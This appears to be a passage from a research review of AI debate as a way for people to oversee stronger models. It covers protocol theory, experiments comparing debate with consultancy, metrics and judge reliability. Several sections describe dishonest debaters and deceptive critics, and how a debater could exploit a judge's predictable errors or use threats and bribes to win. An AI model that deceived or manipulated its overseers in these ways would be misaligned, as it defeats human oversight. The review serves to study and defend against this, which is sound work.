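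5. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is furthest from the truth. This is the third trial, and she says that 50% is too low.
6. A person examines the third trial and finds that the subclaim is true. Alice earns points for the gap between 100% and 50%.

In a longer debate, Alice would split the third subclaim into further subclaims and repeat steps 2 to 5 before anyone consulted a person. Later stages carry more weight, and in this example the weight doubles at each stage. The table gives averages because the protocol draws random outcomes from Bob's probabilities.

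| Source of points | Weight | Size | Alice's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's first estimate agrees with Alice's answer | 1/4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Bob's later estimates differ from his first | 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| The person's verdict differs from Bob's estimate | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | | | 0.80 |

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. If he had estimated 100% every time, she would have earned only 0.25, so his false estimates increased his loss by 0.55 points. He can postpone the loss by staying consistent with an earlier lie, but then he loses more when the truth comes out.

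The protocol handles an obfuscated argument differently. Suppose the claim now requires all three subclaims to be true, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0%. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim therefore has a probability of 2/3, and the chance that all three are true is 0%, which matches his first estimate. Alice has earned nothing so far. If she picks a subclaim and says that 2/3 is too low, she gains 1/3 of a point two times out of three and loses 2/3 of a point otherwise, so her average gain is zero. The same is true if she says that 2/3 is too high.

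Bob has to describe how the subclaims depend on one another. If he gave three subclaims independent probabilities of 2/3, the chance that all three are true would be 30%. That would contradict his first estimate, and Alice could earn points by predicting it.

In general, if the debate has *d* levels of subclaims and each stage has ρ times the weight of the one before, an honest Alice with a suitable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) points on average. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her average across many questions below that amount times the fraction of her answers that are correct, plus a small error. In the example, ρ = 2 and *d* = 1, so an Alice who is always right can count on 0.25 points, while one who is right 80% of the time can average little more than 0.20 against such a Bob. An overseer could therefore use Alice's average score to check whether training has worked.

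### When a true argument is too fragile

A suitable argument has to be *ρ-stable*, which means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors depend on one another. The trial example is 2-stable. If two thirds of a large number of studies support a drug, the claim that most of them support it is about 4-stable.

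The honest argument about the prime number fails badly because Bob can say that exactly one of the 1,000 ranges contains a factor, with each equally likely. His estimate for each range is off by only 0.1 percentage points, but his estimate for the whole claim is completely wrong, so the argument is no better than 1,000-stable. With the weights in the table, the honest Alice would earn 0.001 points, and a dishonest Alice with one hidden error would earn nothing. Repeatedly splitting the ranges in half does not help. Each split is 2-stable, but after ten levels the honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is only 1/2¹¹, or about 0.0005.

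The protocol therefore rejects some true answers. It guards against false ones even without stability, so it is safe to use when nobody knows whether a stable argument exists. The true answers it rejects include ones that rest on mathematical proofs, because a single false step can ruin a proof. The researchers suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for the others.

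The paper's 2025 version defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who have since joined as co-authors found and fixed the error. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

The protection against false answers also has weaknesses. The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but the bound on it grows with *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. Going from three subclaims to ten multiplies the bound by about seven million. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy using the correct answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not how to train one. His strategy is a response to one particular Alice, so the researchers recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

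Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both roles, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The models debated reading-comprehension questions, and a stronger model gave the final verdicts. Bob's training directly rewarded accurate probabilities, but they did not improve consistently. In the runs with the smallest model, Alice hardly changed during training and her average reward was mostly negative. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

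Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. They may be right, but their experiment cannot rule out more ordinary causes, such as small models, short debates and noisy verdicts. They did not test obfuscated arguments. Their result suggests that the protocol is hard to train, but it does not show how well a competent prover and estimator would do.

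### The instance-optimal protocol

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true, using a rule for combining them that everyone has agreed on in advance. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, and she splits it in the next round. At the end, a person judges a single subclaim, and Alice wins if she judged it correctly.

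The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*, which is the same as stability. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible, and this minimum is the sensitivity. He then picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight.

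Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 must be wrong. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a sensitivity of 66/17, or about 3.9. If the claim is false, a subclaim picked at random has at least a 17/66 chance of being false, or about 26%. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one error is enough to reverse the conclusion. Each of the 50 then needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50. Under a limit of 4, Alice would lose immediately, even if she was right.

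The weights do not have to be equal. Suppose a conclusion requires a laboratory result and at least two of three field studies, and Alice says all four hold. The laboratory result gets a weight of 1 and each study gets 1/2. The total is 2.5, so Bob picks the laboratory result 40% of the time and each study 20%. If the conclusion is false, the laboratory result or at least two of the studies are wrong, so he finds an error at least 40% of the time.

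If the sensitivity is at most ρ at each of *d* levels, a false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, this probability is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 3,070 debates are enough to catch a false claim with 95% probability. By comparison, the full argument would end in about 9.5 billion subclaims if every split had 99 subclaims. An honest Alice who can find an argument with this sensitivity always wins.

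This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate only limits Alice's average over many questions. Bob can also follow the same procedure whatever Alice does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. They prove that the protocol is *instance-optimal*, meaning that for any particular argument, no other method can use substantially fewer checks. The proof assumes that the only way to learn about a human judgement is to ask for it.

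In this protocol, Bob needs no knowledge of the subject, only of the argument's structure. An ordinary program could calculate the weights and make the random picks. The optimality proof makes precise Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion that we can trust only arguments whose errors a random search would expose. A debater with a good sense of where errors usually lie might do better, but the proof doesn't account for that knowledge.

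Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, do without the second debater. They object that debate relies on two equally capable debaters, one of whom is truthful. Their method applies to computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. If up to 5% can be wrong without changing the result, the number of judgements to check is a constant times 20, however long the computation is. This version assumes that the prover has limited computing power. They consider it natural to require this robustness, since people make mistakes anyway, and suggest achieving it by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That would not help if most people made the same mistake. Their method also needs a complete description of the computation in advance, while Li and colleagues let Alice decide how to split her claims as she goes.

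### Which assumptions a designer can test

Sensitivity is the easiest assumption to check, because a designer can calculate it before running any debates from the rule that combines the subclaims. If the answer depends on every part being right, as in a proof or a security review, random checks will not be enough. The argument has to be short enough to write out in full, or a computer has to check it. But in many real arguments nobody has stated a rule, so the designer has to write one, and the calculation will be wrong if that rule is wrong.

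The designer can also use questions with known answers to measure how often the judge is wrong about the final subclaims. The theorem of Li and colleagues assumes that the judge is never wrong about them, but even a small error rate matters. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true subclaims. With ρ = 4 and five levels, an honest Alice would lose about 31 of 3,070 debates and a dishonest one might lose only 34, so the designer couldn't tell them apart. With two levels and 200 debates, the honest Alice would lose about 2 and the dishonest one at least 14. Shallow arguments are therefore much safer when the judge is a person.

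To test for obfuscated arguments, the experimenters need to know where the error is without the debaters knowing. They can arrange this by multiplying two secret primes and having Alice argue that the product is prime. Planting errors in long arguments about other subjects is also useful, but a planted error may be easier to find than one that nobody noticed. For prover-estimator debate, the designer can check Bob's probabilities against known answers and keep training him against a fixed Alice to see whether her score falls.

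These tests cover only the strategies that the debaters used, but a safety case built on debate needs something close to the theorems' coverage of every possible strategy. If Alice's score stops falling, Bob may have reached his best strategy, or training may have got stuck. Designers also cannot directly test the judge on questions that nobody can answer, which are the questions debate is needed for.

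A rejection on such a question is also hard to interpret. Alice may have been wrong, or she may have been right but lacked a stable argument. If she knows the answer through something like an expert's intuition, a stable argument may not exist.

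## Setting roles and rounds, and testing whether debate helps the judge

Most experiments with judged debate use much shorter arguments than these protocols are meant to handle. Agents exchange a few short speeches about a question with a known answer, and the experimenters measure whether the judge does better than without the debate. The result depends on which answer each agent argues for and on what the judge is given in the comparison without debate.

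### Sides, turns and rounds

Experimenters can assign sides to the debaters or let them choose. Assigning sides means that one debater always defends a wrong answer. This is a hard test, because current models rarely defend wrong answers on purpose unless told to. In ordinary use, an agent defends its own answer.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both arrangements in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In their *open debate*, one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other must oppose it. They compared this with *open consultancy*, in which the agent has no opponent. Judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. They caught many more wrong answers in debate, but also rejected somewhat more right ones.

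An opponent that must always object has to invent objections to correct answers. Elasky and colleagues avoid this by letting the critic agree with the proposer. This makes the critic more like a second examiner than an adversary, and a critic that tends to agree can let errors through.

Debaters can speak simultaneously or take turns, in which case the second speaker gets the last word. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy between the two formats. Michael and colleagues had debaters write opening statements simultaneously and then alternate. They hid each speech from the judge until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write.

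Experiments have found little benefit from adding rounds, although in theory more rounds let the debaters narrow their dispute. Kenton and colleagues saw no significant difference between one round and three. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found judges equally accurate after one round and two. A likely reason is that a single quotation or objection can settle most of the questions in these experiments.

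People may still need a second round. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other, in a quarter of the human debates they got wrong. In another 8%, the judge switched sides and stopped immediately. The researchers suggest requiring one more round in both situations.

### What to compare debate with

Each baseline isolates a different part of what a debate provides.

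| Baseline | What the judge gets | What it means if debate does better |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question and the possible answers | The agents' help is worth having |
| Answer only | The proposer's answer, without arguments | The arguments help, not just the answer |
| Assigned consultancy | One agent's case, for a wrong answer half of the time | A second side protects against an agent that often lies |
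| Open consultancy | One agent's case for its own answer | An opponent or critic adds something to that case |
| Double consultancy | Separate cases for both answers | The exchange matters, not just hearing both sides |

Kenton and colleagues used assigned consultancy but thought it was probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The 2024 self-play study also tested double consultancy. On its harder questions, judges were right 56.7% of the time with ordinary consultancy, 62.0% with double consultancy and 65.7% with debate. On easier questions, the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. Debate beat ordinary consultancy by nine points in both cases, mostly because judges heard both sides. The exchange between the debaters added 3.7 points on the harder questions and 0.3 on the easier ones.

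The judge should also get the same amount of text in debate and consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) allowed each debater 150 words per speech and each consultant 300, so the judge read up to 900 words over three rounds either way.

### The experiments of 2022 to 2024

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science-fiction stories. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one.

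Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for each answer and pick supporting quotations. Judges had 90 seconds to read this material and search the story. Some questions had a wrong answer that had misled hurried readers and that people who read the whole story also found the most tempting alternative. On these questions, quotations raised judges' accuracy from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3%, but adding arguments to the quotations did not raise it further (71.7%).

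*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals because the writers in the earlier experiment had not responded to each other. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgment, but the arguments still did not help them.

Michael and colleagues then hid the story from the judge. Their debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could reveal short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Debate now did better than consultancy with human debaters, but slightly worse with GPT-4 in their place. The model repeated quotations it had already used and rarely engaged with its opponent's points.

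Khan and colleagues got better debates from language models by generating 16 versions of each speech and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. Debate then helped both human and model judges.

| Experiment | Could the judge see the story? | Without arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, human writers, one round | For 90 seconds | 73.3% | not tested | 71.7% |
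| 2022, human writers, two rounds | For up to five minutes | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
| 2023, human debaters | No | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| 2023, GPT-4 debaters | No | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| 2024, model debaters, human judges | No | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 2024, model debaters, model judge | No | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. When only the debaters could see a source text, all but the weakest judge model did better with debate than alone. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with debate than alone.

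### Why hiding the text makes debate look better

A judge who cannot see the story starts out close to guessing. Each genuine quotation gives the judge new information, and in a debate two people search for the most useful ones. A judge who can see the story could find the same passages, so debate helps only if the debaters point out something the judge would have missed or misunderstood.

The results fit this explanation. In the single-turn experiment, quotations raised accuracy even without arguments. Kenton and colleagues found that every judge model did best when it read the whole text instead of a debate about it.

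In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024), the lead researcher of the 2023 study described hiding the story from the judge as a stand-in for a gap in expertise, which is difficult to test repeatably. It is a reasonable stand-in when the overseer has no time to read the material, as with someone responsible for a million lines of code. However, it provides little evidence about an overseer who can read an argument but cannot tell whether it is valid.

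### Whether the benefit lasts as models improve

Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The debate result is encouraging because training would make debaters more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker and less consistent trend across a wider range of tasks. Khan and colleagues' consultancy result is also less informative than it looks because, according to Michael, the model judge in that study believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

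Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. They measured ability with Elo ratings from chess, under which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. They fitted curves relating general ability to performance in four games, then estimated how well oversight would work in a chain, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step.

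With a gap of 400 points in general ability, debate had an estimated success rate of 51.7%, compared with 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden backdoors in code and 9.4% for a war game. All four rates fell further for stronger systems. The games differ in too many ways for these results to show that debate is the best method of oversight. Even so, a method that fails almost half the time would not be safe on its own.

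### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps when the judge can see everything. A proposer solved each problem, a critic said whether the solution was right and why, and a weaker judge from the same developer gave the verdict. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Programs were checked with hidden tests, and puzzle answers had to match the correct grid exactly.

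They measured performance with *macro-F1*. For each type of verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 combines two figures:

- **Precision** is the share of the judge's verdicts of that type that are right.
- **Recall** is the share of the answers of that type that the judge identifies.

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. A perfect judge scores 1. The table also includes three mathematics pairings the researchers added in June 2026. The comparison called "consultancy" is open consultancy.

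| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
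| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points (hundredths of macro-F1) for three pairings. It made no detectable difference for the other two, though the experiment could have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points there. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, so they give the overall range as 7 to 16 points.

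In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. For the Gemini pairing, rebuttals raised the cost per puzzle from about $0.13 for a critique and a verdict to $0.49 for a full debate. The experiment covered only single decisions and did not test whether rebuttals are useful in training.

The mathematics results are weaker than the researchers' count of two successes in three pairings suggests. They counted those two because debate beat consultancy, but consultancy made all three judges worse than when they read only the answer. Compared with that answer-only baseline, full debate raised the larger Qwen judge's score by about 5 points, left the gpt-oss judge's almost unchanged and lowered the small Qwen judge's by 5. For the gpt-oss judge, debate avoided the harm done by a one-sided argument without giving any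 extra help.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says.

The first condition compares the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who sees only the answer. In the two code pairings where debate failed, the critic scored slightly below the judge or less than a point above it, so it could add almost nothing to the judge's own assessment. Debate can fail even when a model is better at checking answers than at producing them, which was true of all five pairings.

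One of the programming problems illustrates the second condition. The program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes, so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a given total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program accepted a total of 3. When a Qwen judge saw only the answer, it repeated the examples from the problem statement and approved the answer. After the critic argued that the minimum was wrong, the judge tried three nodes and a total of 3, and found the error.

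A gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another problem. The critic correctly objected that the program failed when the input was 0. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for 0, which it did not, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

To measure this behaviour, the researchers had Claude Opus review a sample of the judges' correct verdicts. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but 31% of debates, and the small Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. No person checked Claude's labels, although labelling errors would not easily explain such a large drop for gpt-oss.

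The evidence for the first condition is better. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was also within 3 points of the critic's, as it would be if the judge simply copied the critic. The researchers later found that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Harder questions may explain some of this drop, but they concluded that much of the time the judge was probably accepting the critic's view without properly checking it.

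If so, the overseer is mostly relying on the critic instead of the proposer. That improves decisions when the critic is competent and honest, but gives little protection against a deceptive critic.

A stronger judge can also make the critic unnecessary. When the researchers gave the larger Qwen pairing's debates to a judge as strong as the debaters, the score for consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805. The score for debate barely moved, from 0.833 to 0.837, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points.

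### Whether the metric exaggerates the gain

Judges can raise their macro-F1 by dividing their verdicts more evenly, even if they are only guessing. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right, and a judge approves 90 of the 100 at random. On average, 45 of those 90 are right. For the verdict "correct", precision is 45/90 = 0.50 and recall is 45/50 = 0.90, so F1 is 0.64. The judge rejects 10 answers, of which 5 on average are wrong. For "incorrect", precision is 0.50 and recall is 0.10, so F1 is 0.17. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, about 0.40.

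A judge who approves 50 answers at random scores 0.50. Both judges are right half the time, but one appears 10 points better. A one-sided argument tends to make judges approve more answers, so debate could seem to help just because judges approve fewer with it.

The actual difference in approval rates was too small to explain the result. In the larger Qwen code pairing, the judge approved 86.4% of answers after consultancy and 79.0% after debate. 73.7% of the answers were right. Random guessing at those rates would score 0.487 for consultancy and 0.498 for debate, a difference of about 1 point instead of 14.

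The judges' errors also changed in a way that extra scepticism alone would not explain. The table shows each type of error as a share of all verdicts.

| Pairing | Wrong answers approved, consultancy | Wrong answers approved, debate | Right answers rejected, consultancy | Right answers rejected, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen, code | 16.0% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Gemini, logic | 18.3% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
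| Opus, logic | 27.7% | 18.5% | 2.5% | 0.8% |

These judges approved fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, so they had not merely become more sceptical. About a quarter of the larger Qwen proposer's programs were wrong, and its judge still approved about 33% of those, down from about 61%. Plain accuracy rose by 7.6 points for this pairing and by about 11 for the other two.

### Measuring the reward for telling the truth

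Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to evaluating oversight protocols by the judge's accuracy at all. They imagine a protocol in which the agent picks an answer and the judge always believes it. If the agent is right 90% of the time, so is the judge, but the protocol provides no oversight because the judge would still believe the agent if it started lying.

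They propose measuring how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log(*p*ₜ) − log(*p*_f)

Here *p*ₜ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and *p*_f is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an agent has argued for that one. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs.

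Suppose a judge gives the true answer a probability of 80% when a consultant defends it, and the false answer 60% when a consultant defends that, so the judge sides with the consultant either way. If experimenters assign sides by coin toss, the judge is right 50% of the time. If the consultant chooses its own side and is honest 90% of the time, the judge is right 90% of the time. The agent score difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29, in both cases, whereas it is zero for the judge who believes everything.

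The experiment used a version of the score that simplifies to 2 × (*p*ₜ − *p*_f), with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. A single argument that the judge could not question scored 1.23, so letting the judge question the consultant seemed to make manipulation easier. However, the agents' instructions also differed, and the experiment used only 100 grade-school mathematics problems and one judge model.

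The measure suits training, where the reward determines what the agent learns. An overseer who has to make a single decision still needs accuracy, because how often the decision is wrong is what matters then. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that their measure is equivalent to a measure of the judge's accuracy when identical debaters speak simultaneously, so their objection mainly affects comparisons with consultancy.

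The same idea applies to a judge who approves or rejects answers. The larger Qwen judge approved about 95% of correct programs under both protocols, but it approved 61% of incorrect ones with consultancy and 33% with debate. If approval earns a reward of 1, correct programs earned 0.34 more on average than incorrect ones with consultancy and 0.62 more with debate. This comparison is less exact because the correct and incorrect programs solved different problems.

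Both ways of measuring also depend on how well models can argue for something false, and testing with models that do this poorly will make any protocol look safer than it is. Michael and colleagues found that dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, while GPT-4 in the same role fooled them 13% of the time.

### A test to run before use

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small set of labelled examples before relying on debate. The procedure below also checks for the other problems found in these experiments.

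1. **Check the answer key.** Collect questions like the real ones, along with answers from the proposer that will be in use. Include at least 100 wrong answers, which is enough to estimate the share that the judge approves to within about 10 percentage points. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, judges appeared to approve 90% of wrong programs after debate and 30% after seeing only the answer. The researchers traced the increase to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. Stop if experts cannot agree on the answers.
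2. **Test the judge with the answer only.** Record what share of right answers and what share of wrong answers the judge approves. If the judge already meets the required error limits, there is no need for a debate.
3. **Test the critic alone on the same answers.** Stop if it is no better than the judge at telling right from wrong. The gpt-oss pairing would have failed here on code.
4. **Show the judge the answer and one critique.** The result that should stop deployment is that the judge approves as large a share of wrong answers as in step 2. Also stop if the share is still above the limit for the intended use, or if the judge now rejects too many right answers.
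5. **Give the judge false critiques.** Write convincing objections to right answers and endorsements of wrong ones. Stop if the judge follows them about as often as it follows sound critiques, unless there is separate evidence that the critic is trustworthy.
6. **Make the agents lie.** Have the proposer defend wrong answers as persuasively as it can, using many attempts and keeping the best. Stop if lying pays as well as telling the truth, or if approvals of wrong answers rise above the limit.
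7. **Add rebuttals and compare again.** Keep them only if they reduce errors enough to justify the cost.
8. **Confirm the result on new questions.** Use questions that played no part in choosing the instructions or the number of rounds, and repeat the test whenever a model or its instructions change. Stop if the improvement disappears.

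## Choosing and testing the judge

A test on questions with known answers shows how often a judge is wrong. That error rate may be enough to judge by if the errors are random, but not if a debater can predict them and steer the debate towards them. A designer choosing between human and model judges therefore has to compare what kinds of mistakes each makes as well as how often they make them.

### How a predictable error decides a debate

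In the halving procedure, the judge checks only one of 1,024 steps. If the judge gets that step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are random, a lying Alice wins about one debate in a hundred.

Now suppose the judge makes the same mistakes every time, and always accepts a certain false result at about ten of the 1,024 steps. Alice gives true numbers up to one of those steps, states the false result there, and follows the rule from then on. Bob plays perfectly and narrows the dispute to that step. The judge approves it, so Alice can win every time even though the judge's error rate is still only 1%.

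According to Carro and colleagues' summary of *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), systematic errors by the judge can let a dishonest debater win, so the judge has to be reliable on every claim that a debater could steer the debate towards, not just on average. Repeating the debate does not help, because the same judge makes the same mistake again. Adding judges helps only if their errors differ.

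The UK AI Security Institute's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes where such errors enter a debate. The debate stands in for a tree of reasoning too large to work through in full, and each branch ends in a human judgment. A debater who influences which branch the debate follows also influences which human judgment decides the case.

A designer can model a judge who starts with a biased view of the question, but other errors are harder to plan for. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or try threats and bribes, which work if the judge merely believes them.

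### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues tested human and model judges on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Each human judge chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read one debate and chose again. About half started with the right general belief about the topic.

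The study collected 507 human decisions but spread them over five conditions. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which fits 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. With consultancy, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, which fits 41 and then 39 out of 80.

The rise after debate is weak evidence that debate helps, because the debate group started below chance. A debate that only made people guess again would have brought them up to 50%. The final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also easily be due to chance in groups this small. Another condition gives better evidence. Before discussing their verdicts in groups, 127 people read a debate and judged it alone, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. That rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but 63% is clearly better than guessing.

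The table compares people with model judges that had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 84.4% to 76.6% with a consultant.

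People gained the most accuracy from the debate, but all the larger models were still far more accurate afterward. An overseer with exactly these questions should usually use one of those models without a debate, because a judge that already knows most of the answers has few errors to correct and could be talked out of many correct answers. The models probably did well because the facts were in their training data, as Carro and colleagues point out, and they would lose that advantage on a question whose answer nobody has published.

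Gemma's result fits an older idea, cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), that debate helps only judges above some minimum capability. Above that minimum, weaker judges may gain more. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, an extra rebuttal turn helped a weakened judge more than it helped the standard judge.

Carro and colleagues also instructed model judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 became more entrenched. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are weak evidence of how models revise their own beliefs, because the judges were instructed both to keep to a perspective and to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

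### Prior beliefs and confidence

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges with strong views. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

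Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Sceptics and the mainstream group each improved by about seven points with debate. Sceptics judged 62.0% of the claims correctly beforehand, compared with 64.2% for the mainstream group, so they were hardly more likely to start out wrong. The study is therefore a better test of debate across political and scientific outlooks than of debate with people committed to a false answer.

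The researchers report that final accuracy in the mainstream group was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. About half of this gap arose because consultancy lowered accuracy. We can use their figures for this group to work out what happened to right and wrong answers separately.

| Mainstream judges' answers | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 55.6% | 40.5% |
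| Wrong before, right after | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Right before, wrong after | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Wrong before and after | 20.3% | 21.2% |

Debate corrected no more wrong answers than consultancy did. Its whole advantage came from human judges keeping right answers that a consultant would have talked them out of. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when a consultant argued against it.

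A judge's confidence is useful if it separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the judge's confidence, as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Debate scored 0.231 and consultancy 0.335. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so people's stated confidence was barely informative after a debate and worse than useless after a consultancy. They were most overconfident when they said they were more than 80% sure.

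Carro and colleagues found confidence more useful as a filter. People who judged debates alone or before a group discussion gave the right verdict 61.3% of the time. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy to 74.0%. A threshold of 85 raised it to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of verdicts met it.

For every 100 questions, the stricter threshold keeps about 28 verdicts, of which 21 are right and 7 are wrong. The other 72 questions need another form of review, because the judges were right on only about 56% of them. A threshold can therefore help decide which questions to send elsewhere, but it does not make the confident verdicts safe to accept, since a quarter of them are still wrong.

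### Whether presentation can change a person's verdict

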